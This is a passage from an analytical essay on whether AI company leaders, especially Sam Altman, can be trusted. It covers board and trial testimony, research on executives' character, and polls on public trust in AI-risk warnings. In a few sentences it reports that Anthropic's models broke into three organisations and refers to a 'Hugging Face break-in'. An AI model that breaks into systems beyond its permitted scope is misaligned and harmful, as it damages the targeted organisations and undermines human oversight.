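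Without examples, staff and investors couldn't judge the charge, and most sided with Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Even Sutskever signed, but he wasn't withdrawing his complaints. He later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). The letter also isn't strong evidence that Altman was honest, because many signers were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his departure put that sale at risk.

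Toner, one of the directors, explained the board's reasons in a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board after she co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper that was more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. In video testimony in 2026, she described a "pattern of behavior", rather than a single cause, involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

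After Altman's return, OpenAI had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal. In March 2024 the company published a summary, which attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or OpenAI's finances. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This does not show that he had been honest, since a board can have good reasons to fire someone without being obliged to.

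OpenAI never published a full report. Altman has said he believes all the directors who joined after his return heard the findings in oral briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this an "absolute, outright lie", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*.

### The agreements not to criticise OpenAI

When Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, he risked losing shares he had already earned. OpenAI gave other departing employees the same agreement. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May 2024 that it bound them for life and forbade them even to mention it. Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to the shares. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take people's shares away.

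Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, since chief executives sign many long documents. But that would mean he didn't know how his company was keeping its former staff quiet. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most people from them. Until then, the people best placed to judge Altman had a strong financial reason to say nothing, so the lack of public complaints before 2024 is hardly evidence in his favour.

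### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 the New Yorker published Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*. They interviewed more than 100 people and spoke to Altman over a dozen times, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They also obtained private memos that Sutskever compiled for the board in 2023, which Mowshowitz puts at seventy pages and Sutskever at 52, and private notes that Amodei kept while he worked at OpenAI. In the notes, Amodei concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

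Sutskever and Amodei recorded many small alleged deceptions by Altman, such as offering the same job to two people or telling contradictory stories about who would appear in a live broadcast, but neither set of records proves one great deception. Some of the examples are very petty. Colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to be a champion ping-pong player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he was probably joking.

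Other accusations are more serious. Several appear in Mowshowitz's post. The one about Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, appears in *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*, a post by the technology writer John Gruber on Daring Fireball.

| Accusation | Evidence | Source's possible bias | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman denied that a contract let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, until Amodei read the clause aloud | Amodei's recollection | He runs a rival | Altman doesn't remember this |
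| Altman told Amodei and his sister that an executive had accused them of plotting a coup, then denied having said it | Amodei's notes and an unnamed person briefed on the exchange | Amodei runs a rival | Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior" |
| OpenAI recorded a director's vote against its for-profit structure as an abstention | Notes from the time | The director, Holden Karnofsky, is Amodei's brother-in-law | OpenAI produced minutes showing an abstention, and says several employees recall it |
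| OpenAI's leaders considered making countries bid against each other for its technology | Documents, Page Hedley and Jack Clark | Clark co-founded Anthropic | OpenAI calls it one of many ideas, and Brockman says he wasn't serious |
| Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had a huge AGI project, and never sent the evidence he promised | Accounts of the meetings | Unknown | Altman doesn't recall putting it quite that way |
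| Y Combinator's partners pushed Altman out because they mistrusted him | Unnamed partners and founders, and documents from the time | Unknown | Altman and the founder, Paul Graham, deny it |

Incidents like these can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose each of ten incidents is 1.3 times as likely if Altman is habitually dishonest as if he is an ordinary, overworked executive. Using Bayes' rule as before, ten independent incidents would raise the probability that he is habitually dishonest from 50 to 93 per cent. If all ten stories came from just two quarrels, the probability would rise only to 63 per cent.

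Some of the sources overlap. Sutskever has said that he got many of the screenshots in his memos from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, so their complaints should not count as independent. But Amodei had left almost three years before the dismissal, and he and Sutskever were never close. The Y Combinator partners knew Altman in a different job. One office feud is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole pattern.

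Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Sutskever and Amodei have since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, and Murati has too. But Sutskever wrote his memos and Amodei his notes while they still worked for OpenAI and had no rival company to promote. Sutskever also owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares when he testified against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he could have lost a lot of money by damaging the company. Altman's defenders can reply that after firing him, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about the idea.

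Rivals have spread some falsehoods about Altman. Farrow spent months looking into lurid claims about his private life, which people across the industry repeated as common knowledge, and found nothing to support them. He said that intermediaries of Musk, some of them on Musk's payroll, were circulating dossiers of such material. Because many people can repeat a false claim, accusations from people who saw the events, or who wrote them down at the time, deserve much more weight than accusations that are merely widespread.

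Farrow believes that Altman avoids conflict, tells people what they want to hear, and often believes what he is saying as he says it. He does not think Altman is a villain. If Farrow is right, people would be unwise to rely on what Altman tells them, even if he is sincere every time he speaks. Whether he means his warnings when he gives them would then matter less than whether he will stand by them when speaking to a different audience.

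Marantz was harsher. He thought Altman must have been lying either when he founded OpenAI on the fear of extinction or when he was writing cheerfully about the future by 2025. But Altman may have changed his mind, and his tone has changed again since that interview. In September he told the Security Council that even a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. He may have been returning to what he always believed, or adapting once more to a frightened audience.

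TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that Altman called the article "incendiary" in a blog post written after someone threw a firebomb at his house. In the same post he welcomed "good-faith criticism and debate", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee. NonZero Newsletter points out that much of the article consists of anonymous claims. Mowshowitz, who distrusts Altman, found the article mostly fair but thought the reporters sometimes chose the framing that looked most suspicious.

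Graham's reply shows how much an accusation of lying can depend on its framing. Farrow and Marantz report that he told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham remembers saying only that Altman had said Y Combinator's partners were happy when they weren't, and so was "either out of touch or lying". He added that Altman's successor made the same mistake. Gruber noticed, though, that Graham didn't go on to say he considers Altman trustworthy.

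### What people said under oath

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He wanted $150 billion paid to the non-profit and both men removed from their posts.

The witnesses gave their names and could have been prosecuted for lying, so their statements are stronger evidence than anonymous quotations in a magazine. Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had all said that Altman misled people or lied (The Standard, *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*). When Murati was asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always." She worried that he told one person one thing and someone else the opposite (Khaleej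 Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had spent at least a year thinking about removing him. Another director who voted to fire Altman spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026).

Two colleagues defended Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Altman also held stakes worth billions of dollars in companies that did business with OpenAI, and Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said he had been forthright about these conflicts of interest. Both men work with Altman, and Taylor joined the board only after the dismissal, so he couldn't say much about what led to it. Achiam's experience is also compatible with Murati's, because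 someone who tells people what they want to hear may seem honest to those who don't check what he told others.

Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he did not give an unqualified yes when a lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy. Musk's side emphasized this in its closing argument. Altman's answer deserves little weight, because a scrupulous person may be more likely than a practised liar to hesitate over the word "completely."

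OpenAI's lawyers attacked Musk's credibility in return, pointing to his varying accounts of the company's early days, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. They also argued that nobody had produced evidence that his donations came with conditions, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported. Altman said his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he controlled it and then died, and that Musk replied that control should perhaps pass to his children. Altman is Musk's rival and was defending himself, so his story deserves the same caution as Amodei's stories about Altman, but the emails from 2017 confirm that Musk demanded control.

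On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors didn't decide whether Altman was honest or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the result a technicality and promised to appeal, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

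### Musk and the six-month pause

Musk registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. About two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he had helped to fund, published the open letter calling for a pause, which he signed. By mid-April newspapers were reporting that he was recruiting researchers and buying thousands of chips for a rival to OpenAI.

Musk didn't break the proposed pause, which covered only models more powerful than GPT-4. xAI's first model, Grok, came out that November and was weaker. But he asked the public to worry about a race while he was secretly preparing to enter it, and as a newcomer he had little to lose from a six-month delay. He wrote at the time that the leading developers would not heed the letter. This makes it less likely that he was counting on the delay, but it also means he signed without expecting the letter to have any effect.

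Courts and regulators have examined Musk's honesty in other matters, with mixed results. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of misleading investors by tweeting that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. A jury later cleared him in a lawsuit that investors brought over the same tweets. He has since lost a trial over claims that he defrauded Twitter's shareholders and has asked an appeals court to review the case, according to Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss*.

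### Amodei, investors and the Pentagon

In July 2025 WIRED published a message from Amodei telling Anthropic's staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't thrilled about it, but wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September. Four months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei listed undemocratic countries that host large data centres among the groups most likely to misuse AI to seize power.

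Amodei's answer was that he wanted purely financial investment and still opposed building the data centres there. The message doesn't reflect badly on his candour, since he gave his staff the real reason and mentioned the drawbacks himself. But it suggests he will relax a principle when he thinks Anthropic needs the money to stay at the frontier. Farrow and Marantz's sources criticise Altman for raising money in the same region. Anyone who counts that against him should count it against Amodei too, though OpenAI has gone further by planning an enormous data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

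Amodei may also have given investors an assurance that he later disregarded. After Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, several people recalled that he or his colleagues had told them privately that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier forward. Nobody has produced a written promise, so the claim rests on memory. Altman's colleagues make the same kind of complaint about him, though far fewer people make it about Amodei.

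A dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 is better evidence of Amodei's character. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a national security risk, Trump barred federal agencies from using its products, and Anthropic sued. Few acts by any of these leaders meet the four tests better. Anthropic lost government business, the dispute was public, and no accident had forced the company to act. The refusal may also have attracted customers and staff who approved of it, but Amodei could hardly have counted on that.

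In the same dispute, Altman said publicly that he stood with Anthropic while privately negotiating to take over the contract, according to Marantz. OpenAI maintained that its own deal contained similar limits. If it did, Altman wasn't strictly contradicting himself, but Anthropic could reasonably have felt that he had told it what it wanted to hear.

### Zuckerberg and Hassabis

The record on Zuckerberg is long but mostly concerns social media. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle federal charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. In a lawsuit over Instagram's effects on children, Massachusetts alleges that Zuckerberg personally blocked a plan to ban filters that imitate plastic surgery, although several senior colleagues supported it. The state says he cited strong demand and a lack of data showing harm. The allegation suggests that he wants such data before he gives up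 a popular product, and he would presumably want at least as much evidence before accepting an AI danger that no one has yet observed.

People also often quote messages he sent at 19, mocking early users for trusting him with their data. He has said he regrets them, and they are poor evidence of his character at 42.

Hassabis's record offers the least evidence. In 2017 the British data protection regulator ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records, but the ruling was against the trust, not DeepMind, and one of his co-founders ran the health work. He had reportedly sold DeepMind to Google on condition that nobody use its technology for military purposes, yet in February 2025 he co-wrote the post announcing Google's new AI principles, which no longer ruled out weapons. He could say that the world had become more dangerous since the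 sale, which is roughly what the post argued.

Hassabis has faced less scrutiny than Altman, so the fact that fewer people have called him a liar doesn't show that he is more honest. No board has fired him, no one has published 16,000 words on his truthfulness, and no lawyer has questioned his former colleagues about it in front of a jury. Companies also pay people not to talk. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had barred people from criticising the company, and promised not to enforce those clauses. They were milder than OpenAI's because they did not threaten shares that people had already earned. In 2025 Meta used a non-disparagement clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a memoir that is very critical of its leaders.

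### Does a chief executive's character predict what the company does?

Psychologists and management researchers have studied leaders' character mostly by looking at narcissism, which they define as an inflated view of oneself and a strong need for admiration. Chief executives rarely agree to fill in personality questionnaires, so Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick looked for indirect signs in *It's All about Me* (2007). For each of 111 chief executives of American computer companies between 1992 and 2004, they recorded the size of his photograph in the annual report, how prominently he featured in press releases, how often he used words like "I" and "me" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the next best paid executive.

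The executives who scored high changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had bigger wins and bigger losses, but did neither better nor worse on average. Shareholders in ordinary companies can live with those swings by spreading their money across several companies. But if a single loss could be catastrophic and permanent, a leader who makes results more extreme is dangerous even if his average results are good.

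These measures would work badly on today's AI leaders. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1, and Altman's was about $76,000 in 2023, so judged by cash pay they would seem exceptionally humble. The size of an executive's photograph may reflect the public relations department's choices more than the executive's character.

Emily Grijalva and colleagues pooled many studies in *Narcissism and Leadership* (2015). They found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Narcissism had almost no correlation with being a good leader when other people did the rating, though narcissists rated themselves as good leaders. So the people who reach the top are probably a little more narcissistic than average, without being better at the job.

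Research on integrity is closer to what people want to know about Altman. Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) combined studies of the honesty tests that some employers give job applicants, and found a correlation of 0.32 with misconduct at work after correcting for errors in measuring the misconduct. If test scores and misconduct both follow a bell curve, someone who scores in the less honest half has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the half that behaves worse, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. This is useful to a company hiring thousands of people but not much use for judging one person. Studies by the companies that sell the tests also tended to report better results than independent studies did.

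*Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (2019), by John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana, reports a stronger result, based on leaked data from a website for people seeking affairs. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in corporate misconduct. Antoinette Rijsenbilt and Harry Commandeur (2013) also found more fraud at large American companies whose chief executives scored high on a list of indirect signs of narcissism. Neither study can show that the executive's character caused the misconduct, because companies already prone to misconduct may choose such executives.

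In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tried to separate a chief executive's own influence from the board's wish to change direction. When a chief executive left for reasons outside the company's control, such as death or illness, the company's investment and borrowing changed no more than they would have anyway. Both changed a lot when the board forced the chief executive out. This suggests that boards often replace leaders when they already want to change direction, and that a leader's personal style may matter less than people think. But Fee and colleagues measured investment and debt, not honesty. No one has done a comparable study of decisions about dangerous technology, and a founder who controls the votes at a frontier AI company has much more freedom than the typical executive in these studies.

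### Character or incentives

Gary Marcus thinks Altman's character matters because Altman may end up making certain decisions alone. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asks whether anybody would want Altman to decide unilaterally to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. According to Gruber, a central premise of the New Yorker article is that companies building frontier models need leaders of extraordinary integrity, not just the honesty that would be enough at an ordinary company. OpenAI's founders agreed with this in 2015, when they recruited people by presenting themselves as the good guys.

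The opposing view is that the job would compromise almost anyone. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) argues that the industry will demand scale and speed "no matter who wears the industry crown". Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future* reports that Farrow, too, has suggested the real story isn't just about one executive. On this view, articles about Altman's lies are a distraction because they encourage people to think a nicer chief executive would solve the problem. Amodei, for example, left OpenAI because he distrusted its leader, and within five years he was explaining to his own staff why they had to take money that might enrich dictators.

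Some invented numbers illustrate the two sides' disagreement. Suppose that when leaders have reason to think a model is dangerous, a trustworthy one would still release it 5 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one 25 per cent. Replacing the untrustworthy leader with the trustworthy one cuts the risk by 20 percentage points. If fierce competition raises these figures to 40 and 50 per cent, replacing the leader cuts the risk by only 10 points, while ending the competition would cut it by at least 25. Suppose instead that competition is mild but an outside inspector stops four out of five dangerous releases. The risks fall to 1 and 5 per cent, and the leader's character makes a difference of only 4 points.

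How much character matters therefore depends on how strong the pressure is and how good the checks are. The pressure on AI companies is very strong, which favours Jacobin's side of the argument, but it doesn't make them all behave alike. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the Pentagon's business, but when the terms became objectionable, Anthropic refused and OpenAI negotiated. Incentives can also restrain a leader whom nobody trusts. Hedley believes that OpenAI dropped the plan to make countries bid against each other because employees threatened to quit, and that this mattered more to Altman than the chance of provoking a war.

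The inspector in the example is also unrealistically effective, because a real one would get much of his information from the company. If an untrustworthy leader hid enough that the inspector caught only one dangerous release in five, the risk under that leader would be 20 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under one who told the inspector everything. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position before they fired Altman. Microsoft had released an early version of one of OpenAI's models in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, according to the New Yorker's account, and McCauley learned of it only because an employee pulled her aside as she was leaving and asked whether she knew about "the breach".

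## Whom does the public trust, and do warnings help?

McCauley sat on OpenAI's board and still learned of the breach by chance. Members of the public know far less about AI company leaders than she did, yet most distrust them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of American adults taken from 24 to 27 September that year, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. It found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24 per cent had some or a lot, including only 3 per cent who had a lot. It also found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

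Most Americans therefore share the leaders' fear to some degree but don't trust the leaders. The leaders' warnings may not have caused either the fear or the distrust.

### What Americans said in the autumn of 2026

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, taken over four days ending on 20 September, had similar results. In it, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. About 69 per cent had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good, and 13 per cent thought it would be bad.

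CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Respondents tended to doubt that AI companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

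The number of people who fear extinction depends heavily on the question. In a Politico poll that month, 63 per cent saw a serious threat to humanity, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, but this includes 26 per cent who called the threat only "moderate". In May, the polling firm Morning Consult showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies. Only 20 per cent agreed that there was a real risk of the companies' products ending human civilisation, according to Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026). The summer's accidents may explain part of the gap between this figure and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, but it also takes less conviction to call oneself "somewhat concerned" about a possible threat than to agree that the risk is real.

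Polls show little sign that the September warnings changed people's general view of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but the margin of error was 3 points. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Both questions were about AI's effects in general, so people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answers.

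The warnings also had less room to change minds because many Americans were already wary of AI. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. It found that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 82 per cent didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. AI company leaders issued warnings throughout those years, so the warnings alone can't explain why opinion improved and then worsened.

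### Trust in everyone else

On balance, Americans distrust AI companies, but they distrust some other institutions more. Morning Consult asked people whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, and subtracted the share who distrusted each group from the share who trusted it. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18, news organisations −22 and the federal government −28. People gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends.

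Most Americans polled still want AI regulated. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters from 2 to 4 May, in which 58 per cent favoured more federal regulation of AI but 83 per cent distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About 4 in 10 trusted neither political party on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

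The British don't like AI companies any better. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59 per cent have an unfavourable opinion of them, compared with 52 per cent for arms manufacturers, 50 per cent for big technology companies and 64 per cent for social media companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Opinions in Britain differ little by party or gender but a lot by how often people use AI. Among people who use it every day, 41 per cent like the companies and 34 per cent don't, while 76 per cent of those who never use it have an unfavourable view. Using AI may make people like the companies, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products.

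### The August poll of young Americans

In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. The trust figures below come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) and the distrust figures from TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*.

| Leader | Trust | Don't trust |
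|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | 35% | 65% |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 31% | about 70% |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | 30% | about 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 29% | about 70% |
| Sundar Pichai (Google) | 26% | 75% |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 24% | 75% |
| Peter Thiel (Palantir) | 21% | 79% |
| Alex Karp (Palantir) | 19% | 81% |

(Huang came between Zuckerberg and Pichai. Hassabis was not among the nine.)

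The ranking doesn't show that warning about AI makes a leader less trusted. Amodei warns more insistently than the others and came seventh. But Altman and Musk, who have been warning about AI since before they founded OpenAI, did slightly better than Zuckerberg, who is much less alarmed. The differences between those three are too small to mean anything in a sample of this size.

The poll also seems to have given people no way to say "I don't know", since each leader's two figures add up to about 100 per cent. This matters most for leaders whom few people have heard of. Morning Consult, which did allow that answer, found in the spring that around three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic or weren't familiar with it.

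Suppose that a quarter of the young people knew who Amodei was and 36 per cent of them trusted him. Suppose that the rest had never heard of him, and that 20 per cent of them said they trusted him anyway. (The 36 and the 20 are invented.) His total would be

0.25 × 36 + 0.75 × 20 = 24 per cent,

which is what he got, even though the people who knew him trusted him about as much as the whole sample trusted Nadella.

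Young adults are also unusually suspicious. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 don't trust businesses to use AI responsibly, more than in any other age group. Pew research cited in *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri, 2026) is weaker evidence of the same pattern, with 55 per cent of adults under 30 more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 per cent of all adults.

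CNBC published its results in mid-August, a month before Amodei's essay, so they can't show how the essay affected his reputation. They came out shortly after Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three organisations. If Amodei had recently lost trust, that might have been the reason.

The survey that Veleonis published puts the leaders in a different order, with Amodei well ahead of Altman. Subtracting the share of voters with a negative view of each executive from the share with a positive one gives Nadella −3, Amodei −33, Altman −51 and Zuckerberg −66. But these figures shouldn't be taken too literally either. The results of a January Morning Consult poll of 1,801 people for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, work out to about −4 for Altman and −16 for Zuckerberg. The two polls probably differ mainly because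 of who was reached and how the questions were asked. The New Yorker article in April and the trial that spring might help explain Altman's apparent fall of 47 points, but Zuckerberg, who was the subject of neither, apparently fell by 50.

### Do people think the leaders mean it?

Pollsters have mostly asked whether people trust AI company leaders, and hardly ever whether people think those leaders believe their own warnings. Morning Consult came closest, finding that only 13 per cent of people agreed that AI companies are "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products", and 12 per cent that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy.

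These results are less damning than they look, because people who didn't agree with a statement weren't necessarily rejecting it. Only 28 per cent agreed with the opposite claim, that untrustworthy people run the companies, which leaves at least 60 per cent who agreed with neither. Many of them probably had no firm opinion.

The statements also concern the companies' intentions towards their products. Someone could believe that Amodei honestly expects a catastrophe but not call Anthropic sincere, because they think it does too little to prevent one. Thirty-three per cent of people said that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about the risks, which is the opposite of the charge that they exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. The list included no statement accusing them of exaggerating, so it can't show which suspicion is more common.

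### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The closest thing to a test of AI executives as messengers is a set of focus groups that the firm Engagious ran with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial while listening to show how they felt about each part of a message. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei were warning of it. The argument was "fairly convincing to liberals" but not to conservatives, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

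For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. The account persuaded many more people, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed to them like fearmongering.

Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other things between rounds. For example, the new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it argued that AI is dehumanising, where the old one had argued that AI makes people stupid. More importantly, the firm replaced the executives with an event, not with a different speaker. The result suggests that an actual accident convinces people better than an executive's opinion, but a scientist's opinion might have done no better than the executives'.

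Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including a compulsory "kill switch" and incident reporting, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If leaders warn of extinction to win public support for such rules, the warnings may be unnecessary.

Randomised experiments can give better evidence, but the available one doesn't separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly gave AI experts one of four texts: a piece by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee; an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies; or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Both the writer and the content varied, so either could explain a difference in the experts' reactions.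 None of the writers ran a frontier AI company. To measure the effect of the messenger alone, researchers would have to give everyone the same text and change only the name on it. Nobody seems to have published such a test with Altman's or Amodei's name.

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about four months when he resigned. His warning drew 142 million views on X, although Axios pointed out that Amodei and many others had given similar warnings before. People may have taken more notice because he had just given up his job. But they may also have been more frightened after the summer's break-ins, and a view on X doesn't show that anyone agreed with him.

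### An evening at Harvard

There is better evidence on what happens when people hear the arguments at length. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments and some counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions.

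*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed a survey both before and after. They answered AI Impacts' question about the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power, but were also told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Given seven ranges to choose from, their median answer rose from the range around 50 per cent to the one around 70 per cent.

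Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate the average, which rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The ranges make the rise look like 20 points. Most people (61 per cent) didn't change their answer, and the newcomers' answers moved furthest.

| How much people already knew about the arguments | Number | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
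| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about them.)

The fall among experts amounts to two people, so it could easily be chance. The audience was also far from typical. Its members chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and even before the talk their median estimate was about ten times the 5 per cent that researchers gave in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Some may have raised their estimates because they felt expected to. There was no comparison group, and Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

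Still, the study suggests that an hour of argument can make some newcomers more worried. It doesn't show how they would have responded to an AI executive. Soares was promoting a book but didn't run an AI company, and he argued that nobody should build the technology. The older experiments on persuasion suggest that Altman could be more persuasive than Soares to an audience that thought the speech would hurt OpenAI, and less persuasive to one that took it for an advertisement.

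### Believing the warning but not the leader

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders. Since these add up to 147 per cent, at least 47 per cent of Americans must have given both answers. The two answers are consistent, because people can believe the leaders' warnings about AI and still not trust them to develop it safely.

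Distrust of AI companies can add to fear of AI, because people who think the companies are reckless have more cause to worry about what they build. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. AI company leaders will be among the humans with access to the most powerful AI.

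Whether distrust weakens a warning depends on what people suspect. People who think the companies exaggerate the risks to attract investors will discount it, while those who think the companies play down the risks may conclude that things are even worse than Amodei admits. A poll that records only how many people distrust him would count both groups together.

### Do people distrust the founders because of their character?

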